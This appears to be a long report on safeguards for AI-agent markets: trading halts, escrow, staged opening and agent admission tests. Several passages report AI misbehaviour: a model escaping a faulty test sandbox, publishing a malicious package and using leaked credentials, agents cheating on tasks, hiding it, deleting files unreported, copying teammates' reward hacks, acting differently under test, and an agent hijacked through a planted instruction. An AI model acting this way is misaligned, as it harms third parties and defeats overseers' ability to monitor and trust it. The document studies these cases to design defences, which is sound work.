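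In the simulated market, sales can quickly trigger more sales. One agent's sale of 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents in calm conditions and by up to 60 cents in a volatile market. Five such sales at once could take $3, or 3%, off a $100 price, enough to trigger the stop-loss of an agent that had just bought. The halt did not help because stop-loss orders bypassed it.

An agent that reaches its loss limit should therefore stop trading and keep what it has. For an agent that buys services, cancelling all open orders is the equivalent of a forced sale. A buying agent that has lost $300 on bad datasets should place no more orders, but if it also cancels ten good orders in progress, it harms ten sellers and their suppliers.

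The principal takes a risk by holding on, since the price may keep falling. In one test the stock's true value fell by 8%, and the agents without controls sold so heavily that their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind those who held. That result depends on the price recovering to its new value. The advice also doesn't suit agents that trade with borrowed money, because a lender that cannot sell the collateral may be left with the loss. Restricting borrowing before trading starts is safer.

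Agents may not come with such limits. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents, and none described a halt that works without waiting for the model. Seven of the designs had publicly released code, and none of that code enforced a loss limit outside the model. The paper on one of the seven, QuantAgent, describes a stop-loss that the released code lacks.

### False halts and the limits of the simulation

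The halt starts when the price falls within a minute by more than three times its normal standard deviation. In the simulated market that is a fall of roughly 0.2%, so two agents that happen to sell at about the same time can trigger it. In an hour without a shock, 400 DeepSeek agents caused 0.6 halts on average and 400 Gemini agents caused 2.4. Each halt lasts ten minutes, so the Gemini agents could not trade for about 24 minutes of the hour.

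Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduced the rate to 0.2 halts an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. Together, the halt and hard limits still kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of what it would have been without agents. The looser threshold is therefore the better of the two, at least in this market.

The simulation has only one stock, and it includes investors who know the stock's true value, never run out of money and are always ready to buy. A market would recover more slowly if its buyers withdrew, as many of the firms that normally quote prices did in May 2010. The simulated agents also cannot move to another exchange, and they cannot try to sell before a halt starts because they know nothing about the halts.

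### Do AI traders herd?

People use "herding" both for traders copying one another and for traders acting alike because they have the same information and interpret it the same way. AI models seem less prone than people to copying but quite prone to the second problem.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether AI models copy other traders. They repeated a 2009 experiment on finance professionals, using four AI models that are now well out of date. Each participant received a private hint about an asset's value and could see what earlier participants had done. The models made rational decisions, meaning ones based on their own hint, 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Earlier trades led the professionals to ignore their hints in about 20% of decisions, and the models in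 at most 9%. When the models ignored their hints, they traded against the crowd.

The models relied on their own hints even when earlier trades were a better guide, and they followed others more readily once the researchers explained how to maximise profit. They made very few rational decisions when the experiment used red for good news and green for bad. Hansen and Lee stress that they were studying individual decisions, not modelling a realistic market.

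In their experiment, participants could receive different hints, but after a false headline, every agent has the same hint. An agent that trusts its own information over the crowd's then behaves like all the others.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found that similar behaviour can be useful as well as harmful. They simulated a market in which AI models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Each AI trader received a rough estimate of the asset's true value. The more AI traders there were, the more closely the price followed that value.

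The researchers then added eight comments to every round, all claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. In a market with only AI traders, the average pricing error grew to between five and seven times the error with random traders. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but only 42% of the orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so when the comments were misleading.

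The results of the two simulations are consistent once we account for what the agents knew. The agents in Ross and colleagues' market had an estimate of the true value and corrected the price as long as they trusted that estimate. Wang and Saxena's agents saw only prices, news and their own positions, so some treated a falling price as a reason to sell. An operator may be able to calm its market by publishing reliable figures, such as prices from completed sales, but nobody has tested this.

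Ross and colleagues also compared seven models in 64 scenarios. After they removed each model's response to mispricing, the remaining decisions were more alike among stronger models, whether or not the models came from the same company. The 21 pairs they compared all come from the same seven models, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide. But it is consistent with what happened when Wang and Saxena mixed their three models. With 400 mixed agents, the largest crash deepened to only 12.8%, but 200 mixed agents still crashed the market in 92% of runs after the false report. Mixing models helps when they respond differently to prices, but much less when they all believe the same false news.

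### When a halt speeds up selling

Investors who see a halt coming may sell to avoid it and so bring it closer, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains how this can happen even among investors who behave sensibly. Shares become riskier to hold as a halt approaches, because investors cannot sell during it. Some therefore sell early, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers.

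When the market neared a halt between 2013 and 2020, S&P 500 futures prices became more volatile and trading became heavier, which fits the theory. But prices are usually volatile in a steep fall, so this evidence alone doesn't show that the prospect of a halt caused these changes.

China provided a more direct test in January 2016. Its new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes when the main share index moved 5% from the previous close, and for the rest of the day at 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index had fallen 5% by 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later and ended for the day at 1:33. On 7 January, the first halt came at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the market opened. Trading then resumed for only about a minute before it stopped for the day.

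The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days. According to Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016), a spokesman denied that the rule was the main reason for the slump but accepted that it had done more harm than good.

Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, studied second-by-second futures prices from those days. Sudden price jumps became more likely as the index approached the threshold. In an earlier period with a similar fall but no halt rule, being close to the same level made no significant difference. Traders also demanded more immediate trades near the threshold, while the supply of offers did not change. Neither general volatility nor the chance of a further fall rose, so the study supports only part of the theory, and its evidence comes from a single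 episode.

The four US halts in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, seem to have worked better. WFE, the trade body for stock exchanges, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts and selling pressure eased afterwards. Exchanges have an interest in defending their own rules, but *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also reports that the halts brought buyers back to the worst-hit shares, although prices were more volatile just after trading resumed.

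The thresholds may explain much of the difference between the two countries. China's were lower than those in the US and only two percentage points apart, even though its market is normally more volatile. In an article from MIT Sloan, Hui Chen advises regulators to set thresholds relative to normal volatility and to look for direct signs that a market has stopped working, because a large fall may just reflect bad news. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in theory that a halt triggered by volatility instead of a price level weakens the magnet effect.

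Agents could be more prone to this effect than people, because they can calculate the distance to a published threshold and act on it at once. In a market for services, a buyer that needs a dataset by Friday and sees a halt approaching has good reason to order immediately, perhaps from two sellers.

### What to measure when there is no single price

A market for datasets or labelling has no common price to watch, but the operator can see orders, deliveries and cancellations.

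| Measure | What a sudden rise may mean | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Orders per principal | A faulty agent is repeating orders | A large new project |
| Failed deliveries in one type of work | A model update or shared data source is faulty | A stricter acceptance test |
| Cancellations per minute | Many buyers have misjudged the same goods | The goods really are defective |
| Share of open orders that depend on one model, supplier or owner | One fault could stop many trades | A supplier has become popular for good reasons |

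Suppose a market handles 200 dataset deliveries an hour and 5% normally fail. The average is then ten failures an hour, with a standard deviation of about three. If failures are independent, 20 or more will occur in an hour by chance about once every 16 days. With an alarm set at 20, a market with ten such types of work would have a false alarm every day or two. Thirty failures in an hour would practically never happen by chance.

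The operator could therefore slow orders and check more deliveries at 20 failures, and stop new orders at 30. It should test these thresholds against its own records, because agents that share a model also fail together on ordinary days. In a quiet market with ten deliveries an hour, the operator needs to count failures over a longer period, since even two failures may be chance.

Concentration changes more slowly and is rarely an emergency in itself, so it is more useful for setting the other thresholds. If 60% of labelling depends on one model, the operator should act after fewer failures by that model, because too few other labellers could take over the work. The operator should also check for shared data sources, since the same source can mislead agents that run on different models.

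### Choosing how much to stop

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues, proposes halts in tiers. The warning signs include a rapid rise in transactions between agents and a single group of agents taking an unusual share of resources. The mildest response is to raise transaction costs or limit the request rate for particular agents or one part of the market. The strongest is to pause all non-essential agent activity. The paper gives no thresholds and does not test the scheme, so the numbers below are only a starting point for the dataset market.

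| Trigger | Response | Who lifts it |
|---|---|---|
| One principal's agents order at ten times their usual rate | Limit them to one order a minute | Software, after an hour at a normal rate |
| 20 of 200 deliveries of one type fail | Halve the rate of new orders and check more deliveries | Software, when failures return to normal |
| 30 of 200 fail | Accept no new orders for that type | The operator's staff, after test orders succeed |
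| Escrow pays the wrong party, or several types of work fail together | Accept no new orders anywhere, and hold payments that the fault could affect | Two people from different organisations |

A local halt is usually better than a market-wide one because it leaves the rest of the market working, but it has to cover everything the fault can affect. If a faulty labelling model has spoiled the data, stopping only the labellers leaves dataset sellers accepting orders they can't fill. The operator should also stop new orders for datasets that need that labelling, while letting sellers with other suppliers continue.

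A general halt makes sense when the fault is in something everyone uses, such as the escrow or identity system. But it may also push agents to a market with weaker controls if the same services are available there.

Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to evade fixed thresholds by keeping their activity just below them, and recommend hidden and changing triggers. Hiding the trigger would also make it harder for agents to rush to trade before a halt. But traders need to know what a halt will do to their orders and money, or they may leave at the first sign of trouble, as some firms did in 2010. The operator can publish what each kind of halt does and how long it may last, while keeping the exact trigger and the running count of failures private. An independent auditor should be able to check afterwards that the operator followed its own rules.

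An attacker might also cause a halt deliberately, perhaps to shut down a competitor. In the dataset market, 20 junk deliveries on top of the usual ten failures would stop new orders. If each delivery carries a $50 stake, this would cost the attacker at most $1,000. If the halt rule counted at most two failures per principal, the attacker would need to control at least ten principals, which identity checks can make difficult.

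### Restarting the market

The agent that caused a halt should have no say in ending it, and neither should another agent that runs on the same model. The operator's staff are not neutral either, because the operator earns no fees while the market is closed. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful interests, or the agents themselves, could capture the systems that control a market. One authorised person should therefore be able to stop the market quickly, but reopening all of it should also require approval from a second person outside the operating company.

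Tomašev and colleagues would allow full activity to resume once somebody has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. A complete explanation could take far too long to find. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one benchmark of failed multi-agent runs, the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2%.

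It is more practical to require evidence that the fault no longer affects trades. The staff could switch off the suspected model, run 50 test orders and reopen at a tenth of the usual rate. If the true failure rate were still 15%, the test would produce seven or eight failures on average, compared with two or three normally. That difference is useful but not conclusive, so the market should reopen slowly.

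Reconstructing a trading decision requires records that the agents cannot change, including the time of each input, the model version, messages between agents and any human approval. Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded everything needed to do this. An operator will have to set its own record-keeping requirements before it admits agents, since it cannot recover missing records after a failure.

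After a halt, the market should require each agent to confirm its waiting orders again at the current price and deadline. It should also check that the agent's mandate has not expired in the meantime. In Wang and Saxena's test of the exchange pause, agents' orders stayed in the queue, and a service market that repeated this mistake could accept hundreds of old orders at once.

### Open orders and money in escrow

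A halt on new orders should not automatically freeze work already under way. Suppose the market has 200 open dataset orders, each with $100 in escrow. Freezing all payments would hold up $20,000, including $8,000 that the sellers owe their labellers. The labellers may have done nothing wrong, but they could run out of money before the halt ends.

The treatment of each order should depend on how far the work has gone.

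| State of the order | During the halt |
|---|---|
| The seller has not started | The buyer may cancel for a full refund |
| The seller is working | The money stays in escrow, and the deadline moves back by the length of the halt |
| The seller has delivered | Evaluation continues, unless the evaluator may be faulty |
| The evaluator has approved the work | The escrow pays, unless the fault could have affected the verdict |

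Without a deadline extension, an ERC-8183 job could expire during a long halt, and a seller that had finished its work could lose the whole payment. The operator may be unable to change the escrow contract's terms later, so it has to build the extension into the contract or allow spare time in every deadline.

Some buyers cannot wait for a halt to end, since a dataset due on Friday may be worthless on Monday. The rules should therefore let a buyer withdraw after, say, 24 hours. If the seller has already spent $30 of the $60 it needs to complete the order, a full refund would leave it with a loss it did not cause. The escrow could pay the seller for the parts that pass the agreed tests, and a fund built from market fees could cover other proven costs. If the seller caused the fault, it should bear the loss itself.

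Stopping a seller's agent doesn't stop the agents it has hired. A labelling agent, for example, may keep working and charging for a dataset that the buyer has cancelled. Tomašev and colleagues recommend tracking every task an agent delegates, so that an order to stop can reach every agent involved. The operator can trace these agents through the same chain of delegations that proves their authority, but it can't control sub-agents working outside its market. Sellers that use such sub-agents should agree beforehand on who pays for work done after the order to stop.

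## Deciding whether a market is ready to open

An operator could build escrow, ratings and a halt for the $100 dataset market, test each one separately, and still open a market that fails. Most safeguards work only when others do, so the operator has to check what each one relies on and who can supply it. The operator can then open the market in stages, with little money at risk until the safeguards have worked together.

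### What each safeguard relies on

| Safeguard | What has to work first | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | An identity that a cheat cannot replace | The cheat drops its bad record along with its name |
| Escrow | An evaluator that rejects bad work much more often than good | Sellers of junk get paid, or dishonest buyers get refunds |
| Dispute decisions | Records of the terms and the delivery, and something the loser would miss | Nobody can establish the facts, or the loser ignores the decision |
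| Spending limits | One running total for all of a principal's agents | Sub-agents overspend together while each stays within its own limit |
| A halt | Up-to-date figures, and someone able to block orders | Orders continue, or the market stops for no reason |

Identity needs the most attention, because it supports safeguards that seem unrelated to it. For example, a market might count at most two failed deliveries per principal towards a halt, so that no principal can force one alone, but an attacker who can register ten false principals could still close the market.

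Some safeguards depend on each other in a circular way. For example, a market might choose its evaluators by reputation while basing reputations on evaluators' verdicts. If the first evaluators approve bad work, the sellers of that work get good records, and later evaluators look reliable when they agree with those records. The operator can break this circularity by first testing evaluators on jobs whose correct verdict it already knows.

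The operator can find less obvious dependencies by breaking one safeguard at a time in a simulation. Reid and colleagues recommend planting faults, such as corrupted results, delayed replies and missing sub-agents, and measuring whether the system contains them. In the dataset market, the evaluator could approve everything for an hour. If sellers of junk finish the hour with excellent ratings, the ratings add no protection beyond the evaluator's.

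### Who can supply each safeguard

Reid and colleagues sort agent systems into three tiers by the rules all the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, which they write together or a marketplace sets. In an open environment, agents deal with strangers and no authority covers them all. The tiers would apply to the dataset market as follows.

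| Safeguard | One organisation | Federation | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | The organisation's own accounts | A shared register that members must use | Only for agents that volunteer |
| Verification | Staff can inspect both agents | An evaluator named in the rules | An evaluator that both sides accept for each job |
| Records | Internal logs | Logs that members sign and can combine | Public payments, but often not the terms or the work |
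| Dispute decisions | A manager | An arbitrator named in the rules | A court, if the victim can find the principal |
| Halt | Staff can switch off every agent | The marketplace can stop trades that pass through it | Nobody can stop all trading |

In an open environment, each company can stop its own agents, and some escrow contracts have a pause function. The issuer of the stablecoin used for nearly all x402 payments could probably come closest to imposing a general halt, since issuers can usually freeze accounts. But the issuer cannot tell which orders are faulty, and a general freeze would hurt everyone else who uses the coin.

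In a federation, members can't inspect one another's agents, so no member can test the whole market alone. A member can build imitations of the agents it expects to meet, but its results will depend on how accurate those imitations are. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend joint tests in a shared environment. An operator could make taking part a condition of entry.

The tier is also easy to misjudge. A company that designed its service for people leaves the first tier as soon as a customer sends an agent. An agent can also end up outside its federation. The security firm Zenity Labs used a planted instruction to make an agent open a new chat connection, through which the agent received messages from an attacker's bot. An operator should therefore let agents connect only to services on an approved list.

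For agents that do deal with strangers, Reid and colleagues advise assuming that any counterparty may be hostile. A company can then either sharply restrict what its agent can do or have the agent look for counterparties that follow the same voluntary standards. A market in $100 datasets needs lasting identities, appeals and a way to halt trading, so it should open as a federation.

### Defence in depth

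In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence for agent markets:

- market rules, such as identity checks, stakes and halts;
- minimum safety standards for each agent;
- monitoring by software and by independent people;
- outside regulation, including liability and insurance.

A fault that gets past one layer should meet another. The market itself would be a sandbox with monitored connections to the outside.

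A sandboxed market has a "leakage problem" because every connection that makes it useful is also a way for harm to get out. Having people approve whatever leaves the sandbox helps only at low volumes. If 1,000 orders arrive for approval each minute and a person needs a minute to check one, the market needs 1,000 people checking at all times.

Safety standards also create a lemons problem. Checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones if customers can't tell them apart. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates, backed by regular retesting, that would let careful agents charge more. The certificates work only if customers care about them, and customers may not when most of the harm falls on third parties.

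The scheme depends on the layers failing for different reasons. If each of four layers misses a tenth of all faults, independently of the others, one fault in 10,000 gets through. But if 1% of faults have a cause that defeats all four layers, about one in 100 gets through. An operator should therefore look for anything that could defeat several layers together, such as a model that both the trading agents and the monitors run on.

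### When isolation failed

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. In the tests, all built by one contractor, the models had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. It kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model continued until the evidence was unambiguous.

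Several layers of protection failed together. Anthropic had seen no signs of misbehaviour this severe in its testing before release. A new monitor that reads models' reasoning would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it too treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. Anthropic found that its monitors that block actions in real time reliably catch such behaviour, but the tests had run without the safeguards on its released products.

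The failures also took a long time to find. Anthropic did not discover one incident from January 2026 until August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it.

These tasks asked the models to hack something, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, but a faulty sandbox is dangerous whatever the task. A well-behaved buying agent in a simulated market would spend real money if somebody had left a working payment key in its settings.

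The operator should therefore keep real keys and real money out of the simulation. It should also run a program inside the sandbox that repeatedly tries to reach outside addresses and raises an alarm if it succeeds. These checks need to continue because agents may find a way out of a sandbox that worked at first. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

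Simulating the outside world as well is safer still. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, using language models to simulate every system Astra dealt with. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, but none of the attacks touched a real system.

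### Opening in four stages

Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with narrow, controllable uses, and Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents that can do little. The stages below apply that advice to the dataset market, and their thresholds are only a starting point.

| Stage | What happens | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Agents trade play money with no outside connection | The halt works in time in 20 of 20 drills, and the safeguards contain every planted fault |
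| Admission | Each agent takes tests alone and in a group | It cheats in at most 12 of 1,000 runs, and hardly more often in a group |
| Small sums | 50 principals place orders of at most $10, and escrow holds the money for a day after approval | People review 300 orders and find that the right party got the money every time |
| Higher limits | The operator doubles the limits, one step at a time | Another 300 orders pass the same review, and the operator could cover the worst loss at the next limit |

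If 300 randomly chosen orders contain no error, the operator can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. At $50 per review, checking them costs $15,000, five times the value of the orders. The operator should pay for the reviews, because charging the first 50 principals would keep small ones away.

Escrow can return the buyer's money but can't retrieve the data, so early orders should be for small datasets that the seller could give away without serious loss.

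Dishonest traders can also behave well until the sums are worth stealing, a tactic Reid and colleagues call "last-mile betrayal". The small-sums stage is therefore a better test of the market's mechanisms than of the traders' honesty.

The operator must also be willing to reverse earlier steps. It should return an agent with a new model to the admission stage, and after a serious error it should lower the limits again until somebody has found the cause.

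### How much the market can commit before a halt

The amount that agents can commit before a halt takes effect is

number of agents × orders per minute × value of each order × minutes until the halt works.

If 1,000 agents each place one $100 order a minute and halting trading takes ten minutes, they can commit 1,000 × 1 × $100 × 10 = $1 million in that time.

The ten minutes must include the time it takes to notice the problem. If the alarm depends on an hourly count of failed deliveries, the fault may run for 70 minutes, and the total is $7 million.

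Not all of this is lost, because escrow can refund buyers whose sellers have not started work. But sellers may also owe money to other agents. If sellers have promised a labelling agent $40 for each order, the 10,000 orders placed in ten minutes create another $400,000 of debt.

Suppose the operator has $50,000 to cover losses and wants to keep commitments below that. Any one of these changes would do it:

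- a halt that works within 30 seconds, including detection;
- one order per agent every 20 minutes;
- a maximum order of $5;
- only 50 agents;
- an escrow that refuses new money once it holds $50,000 for unfinished orders.

The cap on escrow is the most reliable safeguard, because it limits the amount at risk even if nobody notices the fault. It also restricts honest trade. With a $50,000 cap, at most 500 orders of $100 can be open at once, so if each takes a day, the market can handle only 500 a day. The operator can raise that number by verifying work faster or by setting aside more money. The operator also needs a smaller cap for each principal, or one faulty buyer could use up the whole $50,000 and shut everyone else out.

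### Testing agents before admission

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, shows how much models differ in how often they cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran agents built on 20 models through 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free storage space and deleted a large file that another team was using, without reporting it.

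| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). If these rates applied to the 60,000 orders that 1,000 agents could fill in an hour, the best model would cheat on about 480 and the worst on more than 37,000. Gray Swan's tasks are not trades, so the rates in a real market could be quite different. But the gap between models is large enough to justify testing, and even the best model's trades would need escrow.

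Requiring a perfect score would be a mistake. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs would fail a 300-run test about nine times in ten if no cheating were allowed. If the limit were 12 cheats in 1,000 runs, the same agent would pass 94% of the time, while one that cheats in 2% of runs would pass only 4% of the time. The runs have to cover many different situations, since repeating one scenario adds little information.

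A strict limit can also make a market more likely to fail all at once, because it may leave only one developer's models. The four lowest rates in Gray Swan's ranking all belong to OpenAI models, so a market that excluded agents with a rate above 2% would run only on OpenAI's models. It would be better to admit agents with somewhat higher rates and give them lower limits and stricter checks.

Agents that behave well alone may not do so in a market. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams whose members could read one another's submissions, 94% of agents that had seen the system accept a cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

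An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a teammate's cheat still cheated. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. An operator that discovers an accepted fraud should therefore remove the work from everywhere other agents can read it and keep it in a closed record for disputes.

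Sellers in a market see less of each other's work than the agents in Vaid's programming teams did, but they may still learn that junk gets paid. A group test could plant one accepted junk delivery in the market's records and count how many agents copy it. Individual tests are a poor guide to whether agents will copy. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, but in Vaid's study it never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

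In both Vaid's experiments and the Anthropic incidents, agents misbehaved when the task had no permitted solution. Anthropic had never tested agents on such a task in a setting that showed signs of being both real and simulated, and has since added such an exercise. A market's admission test should likewise include an order that nobody can fill honestly, such as a request for hotel prices on a date missing from every source. An agent passes if it declines the order or reports the problem.

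The operator can't rely on agents to say whether they cheated, so it should watch what they do. AISI tested five leading models on security tasks. All five cheated and most would not admit it, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Watching also has limits, because an agent may act differently if it recognises a test. In Anthropic's later simulations, newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the situation was not real, so it is unclear what they would do in a real one. The operator should keep its test questions private, as Gray Swan does, and mix some of them in with real orders.

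### What regulators asked for in 2026

Before real money moves, an operator also has to find out whether it needs a licence. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) called for tougher AI rules in July 2026, as banks began to offer agents. By October, the FCA was planning a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). A safe market needs most of these whether or not regulators require them.

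In November the FCA published guidance for financial firms, technology companies and social media platforms. Albu (2026) explains in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that some agent products may need authorisation at launch, while others may come under regulation as they develop. The FCA is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed and scale. Firms must identify which of these activities need authorisation. The guidance also covers the Consumer Duty, an existing requirement that financial firms deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

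Shortly before, the FCA had issued a joint statement on personal AI agents with the other members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which include the UK's consumer protection authority. In the United States, Michael Selig, chair of the futures regulator, discussed rules for AI trading agents in October, according to PYMNTS's *CFTC’s Selig Sees Role for Compute Futures, Rules for AI Trading Agents* (2026).

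The FCA's framework is still a plan, and its guidance mainly explains how existing rules apply. Holding buyers' money in escrow may fall under financial regulation even if a market in datasets does not. If the operator later lends sellers the $40 they owe their labellers, it may also need permission to do so. The operator should repeat the legal check whenever it adds a service.

### The case against designing in advance

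Many market institutions, such as merchants' private judges and US trading halts, developed through use. Rules written in advance can also do harm, as China's short-lived trading-halt rule did in 2016. Agent markets are still small, so mistakes now do little damage, and a designer who sets every rule today may prepare for the wrong problems.

The operator can set most rules by guesswork and correct them with experience, so thresholds, fees and limits should be easy to change. But anything the operator can't add after a failure, such as records and the participants' consent to cancelling trades, has to be in place on the first day. A staged opening also lets the operator learn through use, while limiting the harm each mistake can do, including to labellers and others who never agreed to the experiment.

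Critics of entry rules have a stronger case, because the rules can entrench large platforms. If admission tests cost $10,000, a seller with 100,000 orders a year pays 10 cents an order, while a seller with 500 orders pays $20 an order, which is half its profit if it earns $40 on each. Tomašev and colleagues accept that disclosure rules should be lighter for small firms, and point to a proposal for licensed private firms that would compete to certify agents.

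Competition among certifiers should lower the price of the tests, but sellers will prefer certifiers that pass nearly everyone. A market can avoid this by assigning certifiers at random and paying them from a charge on all orders. It can also let untested agents trade with, say, no more than $20 of unverified money at a time, so a small seller can pay for the tests out of its earnings. This limit again requires lasting identities, since a cheat with 1,000 names could hold $20,000.

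Supporters of permissionless markets argue that these markets need no gatekeeper because programs can enforce the rules, and that without a gatekeeper nobody can shut out a competitor. They are right about 32-cent web requests whose results a program can check. The escrow contract can even enforce the $50,000 cap by itself, without identifying the participants.

The argument is much weaker for the $100 dataset, because a program cannot tell whether the hotel prices are true. Somebody has to choose the evaluator, hear appeals and decide when to stop trading, and whoever does this is a gatekeeper, even if the market is advertised as having none. The contract's cap would also protect only the money in that contract. Anyone could publish a copy without the cap, and agents looking for larger deals could switch to it.
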